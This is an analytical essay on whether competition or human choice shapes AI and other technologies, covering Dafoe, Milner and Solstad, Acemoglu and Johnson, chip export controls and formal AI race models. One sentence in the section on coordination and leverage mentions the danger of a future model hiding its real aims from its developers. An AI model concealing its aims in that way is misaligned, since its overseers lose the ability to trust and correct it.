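In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe explains how competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. Most groups can ignore a technology when it first appears, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. This is the kind of feedback loop that Elster wanted from functional explanations, applied to whole societies instead of firms.

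Dafoe describes several levels of selection, each inside a larger one. Someone inventing a new kind of art can start with only her own ideas. To spread, it has to appeal to the people around her, and someone has to pay for it. A way of living needs land, labour and capital, so it competes economically with other ways. For most of history it also had to survive an attack eventually, even after centuries of peace. In his doctoral thesis Dafoe put the natural environment at the outermost level, since a society can defeat all its rivals and still exhaust its land. The outer levels limit what can last at the inner ones, but they leave room for choice wherever competition is weak.

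Dafoe illustrates this with Thomas Hughes's history of electricity in Britain. Britain kept local power stations under local control, which suited British ideas of democracy, until the extra cost became excessive in wartime and the country moved towards a national grid. Dafoe dates this move to the Second World War in the interview and to the First in his paper. Either way, the British had their preferred system for decades before competition overrode it.

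### Anticipating defeat

Selection by growth alone would usually take far too long to explain such changes, as the earlier calculation showed. Dafoe explains them with vicarious selection, an idea he borrows from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel, which imitates flight conditions, instead of building one aeroplane after another to see which ones crash. Governments and firms can similarly imagine what a stronger rival would do to them and change course before it happens. Stalin told Soviet managers in 1931 that their country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

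Competition changes governments' behaviour faster when they anticipate it, but this also makes the theory harder to test. A government that adopts a weapon out of fear behaves the same way whether or not the fear is justified. Dafoe admits that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could equally explain this behaviour. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, plans its cities or housing to avoid invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still move governments to reform.

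One way to test whether competitive pressure is real is to see whether rivals overtook those who ignored it. Some companies adopt AI because they fear their competitors will. If the pressure on them is real, companies that hold back should lose customers or workers to those that adopt. If they don't, fear drove the adoption rather than real pressure.

### What close-up and long-run studies find

If Dafoe is right, people who study events at close range will seldom see competition at work, because wars and bankruptcies are rare in any one place and year. To check whether scholars' methods were related to their conclusions, Dafoe reviewed 60 works on technological determinism. These were the 20 highest-ranked Google Scholar results for the term in each of three leading journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science*, and *Technology and Culture*). He reports that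 the more closely scholars studied events, the more likely they were to conclude that choices mattered.

The sample leaves out many economists, archaeologists and political scientists who study long-run change, since they publish elsewhere and may never use the word "determinism". The correlation may exist because competition dominates over long periods but not short ones, as Dafoe believes, or because each method tends to produce a certain kind of answer, since interviews record people's reasons, which a graph covering three centuries cannot show. Choosing between these explanations would require detailed historical evidence of what happened after people tried to resist competitive pressure.

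### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. In his account, Japan had cannon and firearms at the start of this period and then in effect uninvented them. The government gathered the gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns, so that people forgot how. Samurai stayed at the top of society, and Japan largely avoided contact with the outside world for some 200 years.

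In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to open Japan to trade. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore, handed over white flags for the Japanese to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, which placed the country under the emperor. Japan's new leaders sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese did choose their way of life, but could keep it only until the West decided to force another on them. Wiblin adds that Japan could hold out so long because it was an island and hard to invade.

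Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) did much to popularize the claim that Japan abandoned firearms. Enomoto describes how people debating gun control today still treat Japan's strict laws as the result of a centuries-old tradition and ask why the Japanese consented to give up their guns. Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's account. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT), the shogunate tightly restricted who could make and own guns, but gunsmiths continued to supply the shogunate itself.

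Guns were also common in the villages around Edo, now Tokyo. Peasants used them to kill or frighten off animals that damaged their crops, and for much of the period people regarded them as farm tools. In the 1840s, before Perry arrived, fear of masterless samurai and other wanderers led people to see guns as weapons again.

The Japanese restricted guns and stopped improving them, but they neither gave them up nor forgot how to make them. Their rulers had ended the civil wars and faced no serious foreign enemy, so they had little reason to want better guns. This agrees with Dafoe's theory, which predicts that weapons will improve slowly where rivalry is weak. But it also makes Japan a weaker test, because Dafoe wanted an example of a society that resisted competitive pressure, and Japan faced very little of it for most of the Tokugawa period.

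The events after 1853 support Dafoe better. Japan's rulers wanted to keep foreigners out, but the foreigners' superior ships and guns made that impossible. The ships and guns did not settle who would govern Japan or how the country would respond, and groups with different plans fought over both for fifteen years. Dafoe chose Japan because it was an unusually clear case, so it cannot show how often international competition speeds up the adoption of technology.

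### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad tried to answer that question with statistics in *Technological Change and the International System*. They observed that many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others, and suspected that competition between states explains these waves. New technologies usually harm someone powerful, such as canal owners when railways arrive, and those people press the government to obstruct the technology. Milner and Solstad thought that governments would be more willing to resist this pressure when they worried about other states.

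They put this into a mathematical model. A government wants the support of consumers, who like a new technology, and of established firms, which dislike it. It also wants to prevail in any dispute with another state, which happens with probability *p*. The other state's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between −*γ* and *γ*, so *γ* measures how unequal states are. Adopting the technology makes the country stronger, but this changes the outcome of a dispute only if the rival is close in strength. The benefit of extra strength is therefore proportional to *p*/*γ*. If *γ* halves, the benefit doubles, because close rivals are twice as likely. The government then supports the technology more, and even the firms oppose it less, since they too suffer if their country loses.

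To test the model, Milner and Solstad followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how much the number of units per person grew each year, and stopped following a technology once use began to fall in the country that used it most. Otherwise a country that replaced telegrams with telephones would appear to be falling behind. They measured the concentration of power in the world as

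> √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of states and πᵢ is the share of the world's power held by state *i*. That share is an average of the state's shares of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The result is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

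Their main analysis used 82,567 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in a technology's use per person rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, which cuts the time it takes to double from about 16 years to about 12. The relationship became about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in an international dispute.

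The result is less certain than its 82,567 observations make it look, because concentration has only one value a year, and so fewer than 200 values in total. Milner and Solstad therefore ran a second test with one observation for each of 188 years. In that test, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. When they controlled for the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by more than a third. Other changes over the same decades could explain part of the remaining effect.

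They also found that changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this shows which came first but does not prove that one caused the other. Their measure of concentration also includes a country's steel output and energy use, which partly reflect the technology it has already adopted. When they recalculated concentration without those two measures, the relationship became slightly stronger.

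Sweden's railways show how the effect might come about. By 1853 Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to build them with private money had failed. Opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes already knew that railways could carry troops, so the decision followed from a change in how safe they felt rather than from any discovery about what the technology could do.

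This evidence favours Dafoe's theory over the Mechanize argument, in which Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way "regardless of what choices we make now". Milner and Solstad find that the pace of adoption depends on how power is distributed among states, and that governments greatly speed or slow it. Their results cover only the spread of physical equipment, so they don't show whether someone will invent a given AI system.

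They also complicate the common description of AI as a race between two countries. In Milner and Solstad's theory, when power is concentrated in two states, other countries face less pressure, and the two can more easily agree to withhold a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Milner and Solstad think that such restrictions by suppliers matter most for advanced technology, such as chipmaking equipment, and that their theory may apply less well there. This exception could cover much of what AI developers depend on.

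### Conditions for the argument to work

The case made by Dafoe and by Barnett and colleagues is good when three conditions hold: rivalry is strong enough to threaten those who abstain from the technology, the technology brings a large advantage quickly, and nothing else does nearly as well. Tokugawa Japan did not face such rivalry until foreign fleets arrived.

AI may not meet the condition of giving a quick advantage, at least in war. *Engines of Power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, compares AI with electricity. Electricity transformed armed forces, but it took many decades to spread through them, and their gains depended on the engineers, factories and power networks in the civilian economy. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for the military to exploit electricity fully. Britain's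 armed forces had a stronger industry behind them and gained more. If AI spreads in the same way, a state that starts a few years late may lose less than its generals fear, but a state that neglects its civilian industry may fall behind even if it has excellent weapons.

The closest substitute for AI that replaces workers is AI that workers supervise. Barnett and colleagues illustrate the advantage of full automation with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner needs someone in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. But there are many levels of supervision in between. Suppose a person cleans a room for $100, a robot does it for $10, and supervising the robot adds $5 because it takes 5% of the time that cleaning would. Supervised robots then reduce the cost from $100 to $15, and removing the supervisors saves only another $5.

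If a firm kept its supervisors while a rival dismissed its own, the firm's costs would be 50% higher than the rival's, which could ruin it in a competitive market. A country that required every firm to keep them would pay an extra $5 a room, which it could probably afford for a long time. So competition may make full automation irresistible to firms but not to a government. The pressure on the government would grow if AI became much cheaper, or if the economy grew until it ran out of supervisors. A thousand robots working at once would need 50 supervisors, so a billion would need 50 million.

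### Determinists who are alarmed

A person can accept most of this argument and still dread the result. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, is by a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks the way a society produces things largely shapes what kind of society it is. Rice farmers have to manage irrigation together, while wheat suits separate family farms. Governments that live off oil or minerals depend less on their citizens and often treat them worse. He fears that AI could have the same effect everywhere. If a government no longer needs its people's work, they have to rely on its kindness or on whatever power they have left.

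Dafoe makes a similar point about farming, which spread even though the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare declined for a long time after people took it up. Competition favours practices that help a group gain resources and defeat its neighbours, whether or not the group's members benefit.

*Water Above the Ocean* also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. In its view, Britain was bound to lose its empire. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, two countries could both end up automating most work but have very different histories before then.

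### Coordination and leverage

Critics of the Mechanize argument say it leaves out coordination. Humanity does not act as a single agent today, but its ability to act together has changed over time and may increase. A civilisation that could make joint decisions could choose among the technologies open to it. Barnett and colleagues assume that rivalry is permanent, and their conclusion depends on that assumption.

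Dafoe's theory allows for this objection, because he thinks the pressure comes from competition and would end if an agreement ended the competition. He told 80,000 Hours that global coordination would be nearly enough for a good outcome, since a coordinated world could limit its use of AI to what was safe. But he does not expect coordination to happen by itself. Even if each country's AI did exactly what its government wanted, rival governments could still use their AIs against one another. A partial agreement might also fail in the way his theory predicts, if a country outside it gained enough to threaten its members.

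Dafoe also thinks that individuals and small groups can make a difference if they choose the right place to act, but that in many places the system counteracts their efforts. If someone develops a useful technology early, for instance, the market may soon have produced it anyway. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI developed it, and it became essential to commercial chatbots. Dafoe guesses that without them it might have arrived two years later, once companies needed it to make a good product.

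He therefore recommends safety work that the market would not pay for in time. His example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car, sparing drivers a wait of decades. In AI, he points to the danger that a future model might hide its real aims from its developers. Companies have less reason to solve that problem while their current products sell well without a solution. He also advises people to think hard at the start of a large investment, before technological momentum sets in.

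Redirecting a technology altogether is harder. Someone has to find two workable paths, and if the better one were easy to see, a business would probably be pursuing it already. Then they have to predict where each path leads, including the later technologies it would produce, and Dafoe thinks people are very bad at this.

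## The case that developers and states decide

Dafoe doubts that people can redirect a technology well, while others think people already redirect technologies, often badly. In *Rebalancing AI*, which draws on *Power and Progress*, their history of technology and prosperity, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue that a new technology has no single, inevitable path. In their view, the same knowledge can yield tools that watch workers, replace them or give them new tasks, and the people who direct innovation decide which tools get built.

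This position is most persuasive where few actors control a technology, their options have very different consequences, and the technology does not determine which option they take. Few actors control frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) add in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a handful of dominant firms set the direction for many others, because start-ups build what those firms will buy. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize argument, Drago points to the scarcity of people who can advance the technology. He mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which reportedly had to raise it by half.

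Having only a few developers doesn't guarantee that they can choose freely, since a Prisoner's Dilemma can trap even two. The claim that developers and states decide social outcomes also needs evidence that they had real options and that those options would have led to different outcomes.

### Tools that replace workers and tools that assist them

Economists who study directed technical change start from the idea that inventors choose which technology to work on based on expected profit, which depends on how many customers want a tool and how much they will pay for it. Once research has improved one kind of tool, more customers want it, which attracts more research. A tax or subsidy can therefore keep influencing research after it ends.

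Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the options with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One would guide an untrained person through each repair, so the airline would no longer need certified mechanics. The other would help a certified mechanic diagnose faults and choose tests, and would be useful only to someone who knows aircraft. Both could keep the planes flying, but the first would make the mechanics' training worthless, while the second would make it more valuable.

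Historically, new kinds of work have offset much of the damage from automation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Labour's share of national income in the United States rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation. Since then, automation has continued while the creation of new work has slowed, especially for people without degrees.

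Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why firms may not do more to assist workers, even though doing so can be very productive. One is that the US tax code taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software. Suppose that a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and software can do it for $110. With a tax of 25% on wages and 5% on software, the worker costs the firm $125 and the software costs $115.50, so the firm automates the task even though the software uses more resources.

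A firm may also automate to avoid sharing its profits. Suppose it pays a worker $100, he could earn $70 elsewhere, and a machine would do his job for $90. The firm saves $10 by replacing him, but society loses $20 because it spends $90 on the machine to free a worker whose next-best job is worth $70. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms target automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could get elsewhere.

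They attribute the rest to developers. Companies that have learned to sell automation keep selling it, and AI researchers have long seen the field's highest goal as a machine that outdoes people at everything.

Governments can push technology in another direction, partly because they are such large customers. US public insurance programmes pay for 43% of the country's health spending. After a 2009 law offered American hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. The law changed how fast hospitals adopted an existing technology, so it is better evidence about adoption than about invention.

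Businesses often reply that competition leaves them no choice but to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that firms choose differently in countries where workers have more power, and that those countries still have globally competitive businesses. The economist Joshua Gans finds this answer compelling in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* If it is right, competition rules out fewer options than businesses claim. The comparison doesn't show whether firms in those countries would stay competitive if AI made automation much cheaper.

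In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans doubts that anyone could tell from the 2026 paper what "pro-worker AI" is. Such AI is hard to identify because the same program can assist an expert in one firm and let another firm do without experts. Noahpinion, in *Book review*, was not convinced by *Power and Progress* that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI development aims at automation, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment.

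Their case also depends on capabilities. They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement partly because it is unreliable. A doctor can use an adviser that is sometimes wrong, but a hospital cannot let an equally fallible robot surgeon work alone. As systems become more reliable, this reason for keeping the doctor weakens. The tax and bargaining arguments would remain, but a government would have to offset a larger cost advantage from automation to change what firms do.

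### Solar power

Drago's main historical example is renewable energy. For a long time it cost too much to compete with coal and oil, but it became competitive after governments and investors supported it because they disliked the effects of burning fossil fuels. He says renewables now provide close to half of all electricity, but that figure is nearer to their share of generating capacity. They supply about a third of the world's electricity, and much of that comes from hydropower, an older technology. Solar panels are a better example because their cost fell so much.

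Solar panels cost over $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and about 40 cents per watt in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. Over that period, the price fell by roughly 20% each time the world's cumulative production doubled, a pattern economists call a learning curve. Manufacturers find cheaper methods as they make more panels, and larger factories lower the cost further.

A technology that starts out expensive can struggle to find enough buyers to move down its learning curve. Suppose it costs ten times as much as its rival and gets 20% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles. It needs a little over ten doublings to catch up, which means producing about 1,250 times as much as has been made so far. Few ordinary customers will pay the higher price in the meantime. From 2000, Germany subsidised solar power by guaranteeing panel owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years,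 several times the market price. Japan had subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and China later supported the factories that supplied much of the world.

A determinist can reply that solar would have succeeded without subsidies. Panels already had unsubsidized customers, such as the operators of satellites and remote telephone relays, and their price had fallen by more than 90% before the German law. The learning curve, which links falling prices to rising production, may also exaggerate the effect of subsidies, because people buy more panels when research makes them cheaper.

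Even if the reply is right, subsidies could greatly change when the technology catches up. In the example above, suppose cumulative production would have grown by 15% a year without subsidies, doubling every five years. The technology would have caught up after about 51 years, or after about 21 if subsidies had raised the growth rate to 40%. Thirty more years of burning coal is a large social outcome, so the subsidies mattered even if solar power was bound to become cheap eventually. Any single government mattered less, because several were subsidising solar.

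Drago hopes that AI that assists people will follow a similar curve. He argues that it has more potential customers than AI that replaces people, so its developers will get feedback faster. He also thinks the time to support it is now, while ordinary people still earn enough to be good customers. Like the founders of Mechanize, he has a business interest in the matter, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds the kind of AI he recommends.

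A weakness of the solar analogy is that making panels cheaper did not make coal cheaper, whereas AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them can run on the same models. Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using the same technology. A government that subsidised AI assistants might therefore pay for improvements that make it easier to replace workers. Subsidising training in how to use AI, or lowering taxes on labour to match those on software, would avoid some of this problem.

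### Releasing a model

A developer can have a capability for months or years before the public can use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had finished training the series of models behind it early that year. Software developers could already pay for access to similar models. OpenAI trained one of them for conversation and put it on a free website.

Google had a comparable system. It demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 and let small groups of people try restricted versions from August 2022, but it did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023. Its managers worried that a chatbot's false answers would damage the company's reputation. For several months, then, the public could use only one of the two companies' chatbots, mostly because the companies had made different decisions.

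Drago argues that the current boom in AI investment followed from OpenAI's decision. He also credits earlier decisions that made little commercial sense, such as Google's publication of the transformer design these models rely on and the donations that funded OpenAI's founding as a non-profit.

The ChatGPT case only partly supports the view that developers' choices drive outcomes. By Drago's own account, most people at OpenAI did not expect the product to succeed, so they can hardly have chosen the boom that followed its release. The companies' circumstances also explain some of why OpenAI released first. Google had a profitable search engine and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI had much less to lose. Someone who knew this could have guessed which company would go first without knowing anything about its managers.

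Anthropic made the opposite kind of decision in 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of offering the model to everyone. The restriction changed what an ordinary company could do with the model without changing the model's capabilities. But if a developer restricts a model because it could do serious harm, the capability is part of the explanation. The choice view is right about such a case to the extent that another developer would have sold the same model to anyone who paid.

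### Chips for China

Governments can also decide who gets the hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most such chips, responded with weaker versions that complied with the rules. One of these, the H20, was not among the fastest chips, but it was good at inference, which means running a model after training.

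The second Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again in July 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them. When the administration had asked for public comments on its AI strategy that March, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware. The H20's capabilities did not change between March and July, but by July Huang had persuaded the president.

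Phenomenal World also describes a cause besides Huang's persuasiveness. American technology companies had come to see the controls as reducing their earnings and wanted foreign customers, while national security officials still wanted to hold China back. On this account, another executive might soon have made the same argument. But the president could have sided with the officials, some of whom had served in his first administration and protested loudly.

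Either government could stop chip sales that Nvidia wanted to make in China, so US permission alone did not produce them. After the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue, but export volumes were low, according to reports in July 2026.

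The controls' effect on Chinese AI is harder to determine. Phenomenal World argues that they failed, citing DeepSeek-R1, a capable and efficient model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. Either DeepSeek managed without American chips, which would mean China does not need them, or it obtained them illegally, which would mean the controls can be evaded. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had obtained the chips through Singapore.

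US export controls may have held back Chinese AI even though DeepSeek built a good model. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which R1 was based, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Companies could have bought these chips legally until the United States restricted them in October 2023. DeepSeek's success also does not show how many more good models China would have produced with unlimited chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

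Estimating the effect of the controls would require comparing Chinese AI with what it would have been without them, and no other country is a close match. The gap between Chinese and American models also reflects investment, talent and experience, so it doesn't measure the effect of the controls. That effect may also have changed direction over time. A chip shortage slows developers at first, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and a reason to improve. Phenomenal World argues that the controls are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as contained it, but gives no estimate. The evidence shows that governments decided who could buy which chips, but the size of the effect on China's AI is uncertain, and so is its direction over the long run.

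### A model of the race

Developers and states each have to consider what their rivals will do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can move faster by neglecting safety. Unlike the two games between developers described earlier, it has any number of teams, and each chooses a degree of caution instead of simply pausing or proceeding. It works as follows:

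1. There are *n* teams. Chance gives each a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
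5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If *μ* is large, the outcome of the race depends mostly on skill and cutting corners helps a team little, but if *μ* is small, the most reckless team will probably win.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal:

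> *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if this is greater than 1.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to one-half, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Suppose instead that every team knows everyone's capability. The most capable team leads the second by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It would then get *s* − Δ on average, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*, and therefore takes large risks when its lead is narrow.

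In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the largest risks because they need them most. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 2, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
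| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Adding teams usually increases it, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

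Armstrong and colleagues' model is compatible with both views. The number of teams (*n*), the enmity between them (*e*) and the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (*μ*) determine the teams' best choices, and replacing the teams' leaders would not change those choices. But people can change these values. Developers can reduce *n* by merging, and governments can reduce *e* by building trust or agreeing on common aims. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely fixes *μ*, although funders can favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

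A policy can also change two of the numbers at once. Suppose that everyone knows all capabilities, the American leader is ahead of its Chinese rival by Δ = 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of 0.8. If chip controls increased the lead to 0.6 but also raised enmity to 1, the leader would lower its safety to 0.6. These values are invented, but the example shows that a government cannot judge chip controls only by their effect on the lead.

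### What the race results depend on

This race is safer when teams know less about capabilities, which counts against having developers disclose what their systems can do. But that result assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled a race in which luck also matters. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. When luck matters most, cutting corners gains so little that no team does it. In moderately decisive races, the risk is highest when each team knows only its own capability, so disclosure helps. The risk is highest under disclosure only in highly decisive races.

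*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a journal article on their model, applies it to states. It explains why disclosure reduces competition when states discover they are far apart in the race, but intensifies it when they discover they are close.

In the 2013 model, risk also depends only on the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser add to the danger too, for instance by testing an immature version of the technology. Less capable actors then become more careful, because their precautions matter even if they lose. But each actor bears less of the consequence of its own carelessness, and this effect is stronger, so overall risk increases. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

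All these calculations assume that people choose the best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed what paired volunteers chose. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

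Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of each player's attitude to risk did not predict them. The experimenters had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and players who liked risk to be less careful. In analyses they had not planned, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so. In one model, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind.

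This fits the idea that people respond more to a rival than to the danger, but the result comes from an unplanned analysis and needs repeating. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race a disaster hits everyone. And volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like heads of state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. In the 2013 model, by contrast, ignorance of capabilities makes teams more careful, but that model includes no public or government that could object or intervene.

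### A few people at decisive moments

A bolder argument for the choice view is that most decisions change little, but at certain moments one person's judgment determines which of two very different courses history takes. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine that American ships were trying to force to the surface. If a war started by either incident would have destroyed much of civilisation, these two decisions explain more about the following decades than any trend in technology does.

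On this view, small differences also accumulate. If many such moments occur and each could go either way, two histories that start out alike will end up different. A few executives and officials may face such moments over AI.

The examples are less clear than they appear. Had Petrov reported an attack, his superiors could still have doubted him, so war would have been more likely but not certain. People also remember the officers who faced a crisis and forget the many whose decisions would have made no difference, which makes decisive moments seem more common than they are.

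More importantly, two states created the situation in which Petrov's decision mattered, by aiming missiles at each other and leaving only minutes to respond. Suppose a warning system produces 20 serious false alarms over its lifetime, and the officer on duty has a 95% chance of staying calm each time. The chance that all 20 pass safely is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Halving the number of alarms raises it to about 60%, and so does finding officers half as likely to panic. The officers' character matters, but so do the people who designed the system and the rivalry that made both sides want it.

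A chief executive's decision about whether to release an AI model can affect millions of people because his company owns the model, its competitors are few, and the law leaves the decision to him. These conditions explain why the decision was his to make, but they do not by themselves show, as a determinist might claim, that they and not the executive explain the outcome. That depends on whether anyone else in his position would have made the same decision.

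## Would the same AI have arrived anyway?

The same test applies to whoever builds a system first. If OpenAI had never trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, would someone else have trained a similar model, and how much later? The capability view implies a short delay and a similar model, while the choice view implies either a long delay or a model different enough to change what followed.

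Nobody can rerun the past without OpenAI, but two people have sometimes made the same invention independently. In those cases, the second inventor shows roughly what would have happened without the first. If the second finished a month later, then without the first the world would have waited about a month longer for the invention.

### Inventors who got there together

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In a passage quoted by Kelly (2010), they named six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors both existed. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) argues more generally that discoveries become "virtually inevitable"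 when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton added that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this idea for centuries.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's stronger claim that independent multiple discovery is the dominant pattern and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. They add three examples. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by passing an electric current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran the first jet engines, reportedly a month apart.

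Aluminium is the clearest case. Dynamos had recently made large electric currents cheap, and two men in their early twenties on different continents discovered the same process within months of each other. The jet engine is a less clear case. Von Ohain had the backing of an aircraft manufacturer, and a plane with his engine flew in August 1939. Whittle had patented his design in 1930, but the British Air Ministry took little interest, and he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the renewal fee. The first British jet did not fly until May 1941. The engines came one month apart, but the aircraft flew 21 months apart, and decisions about money caused most of that delay.

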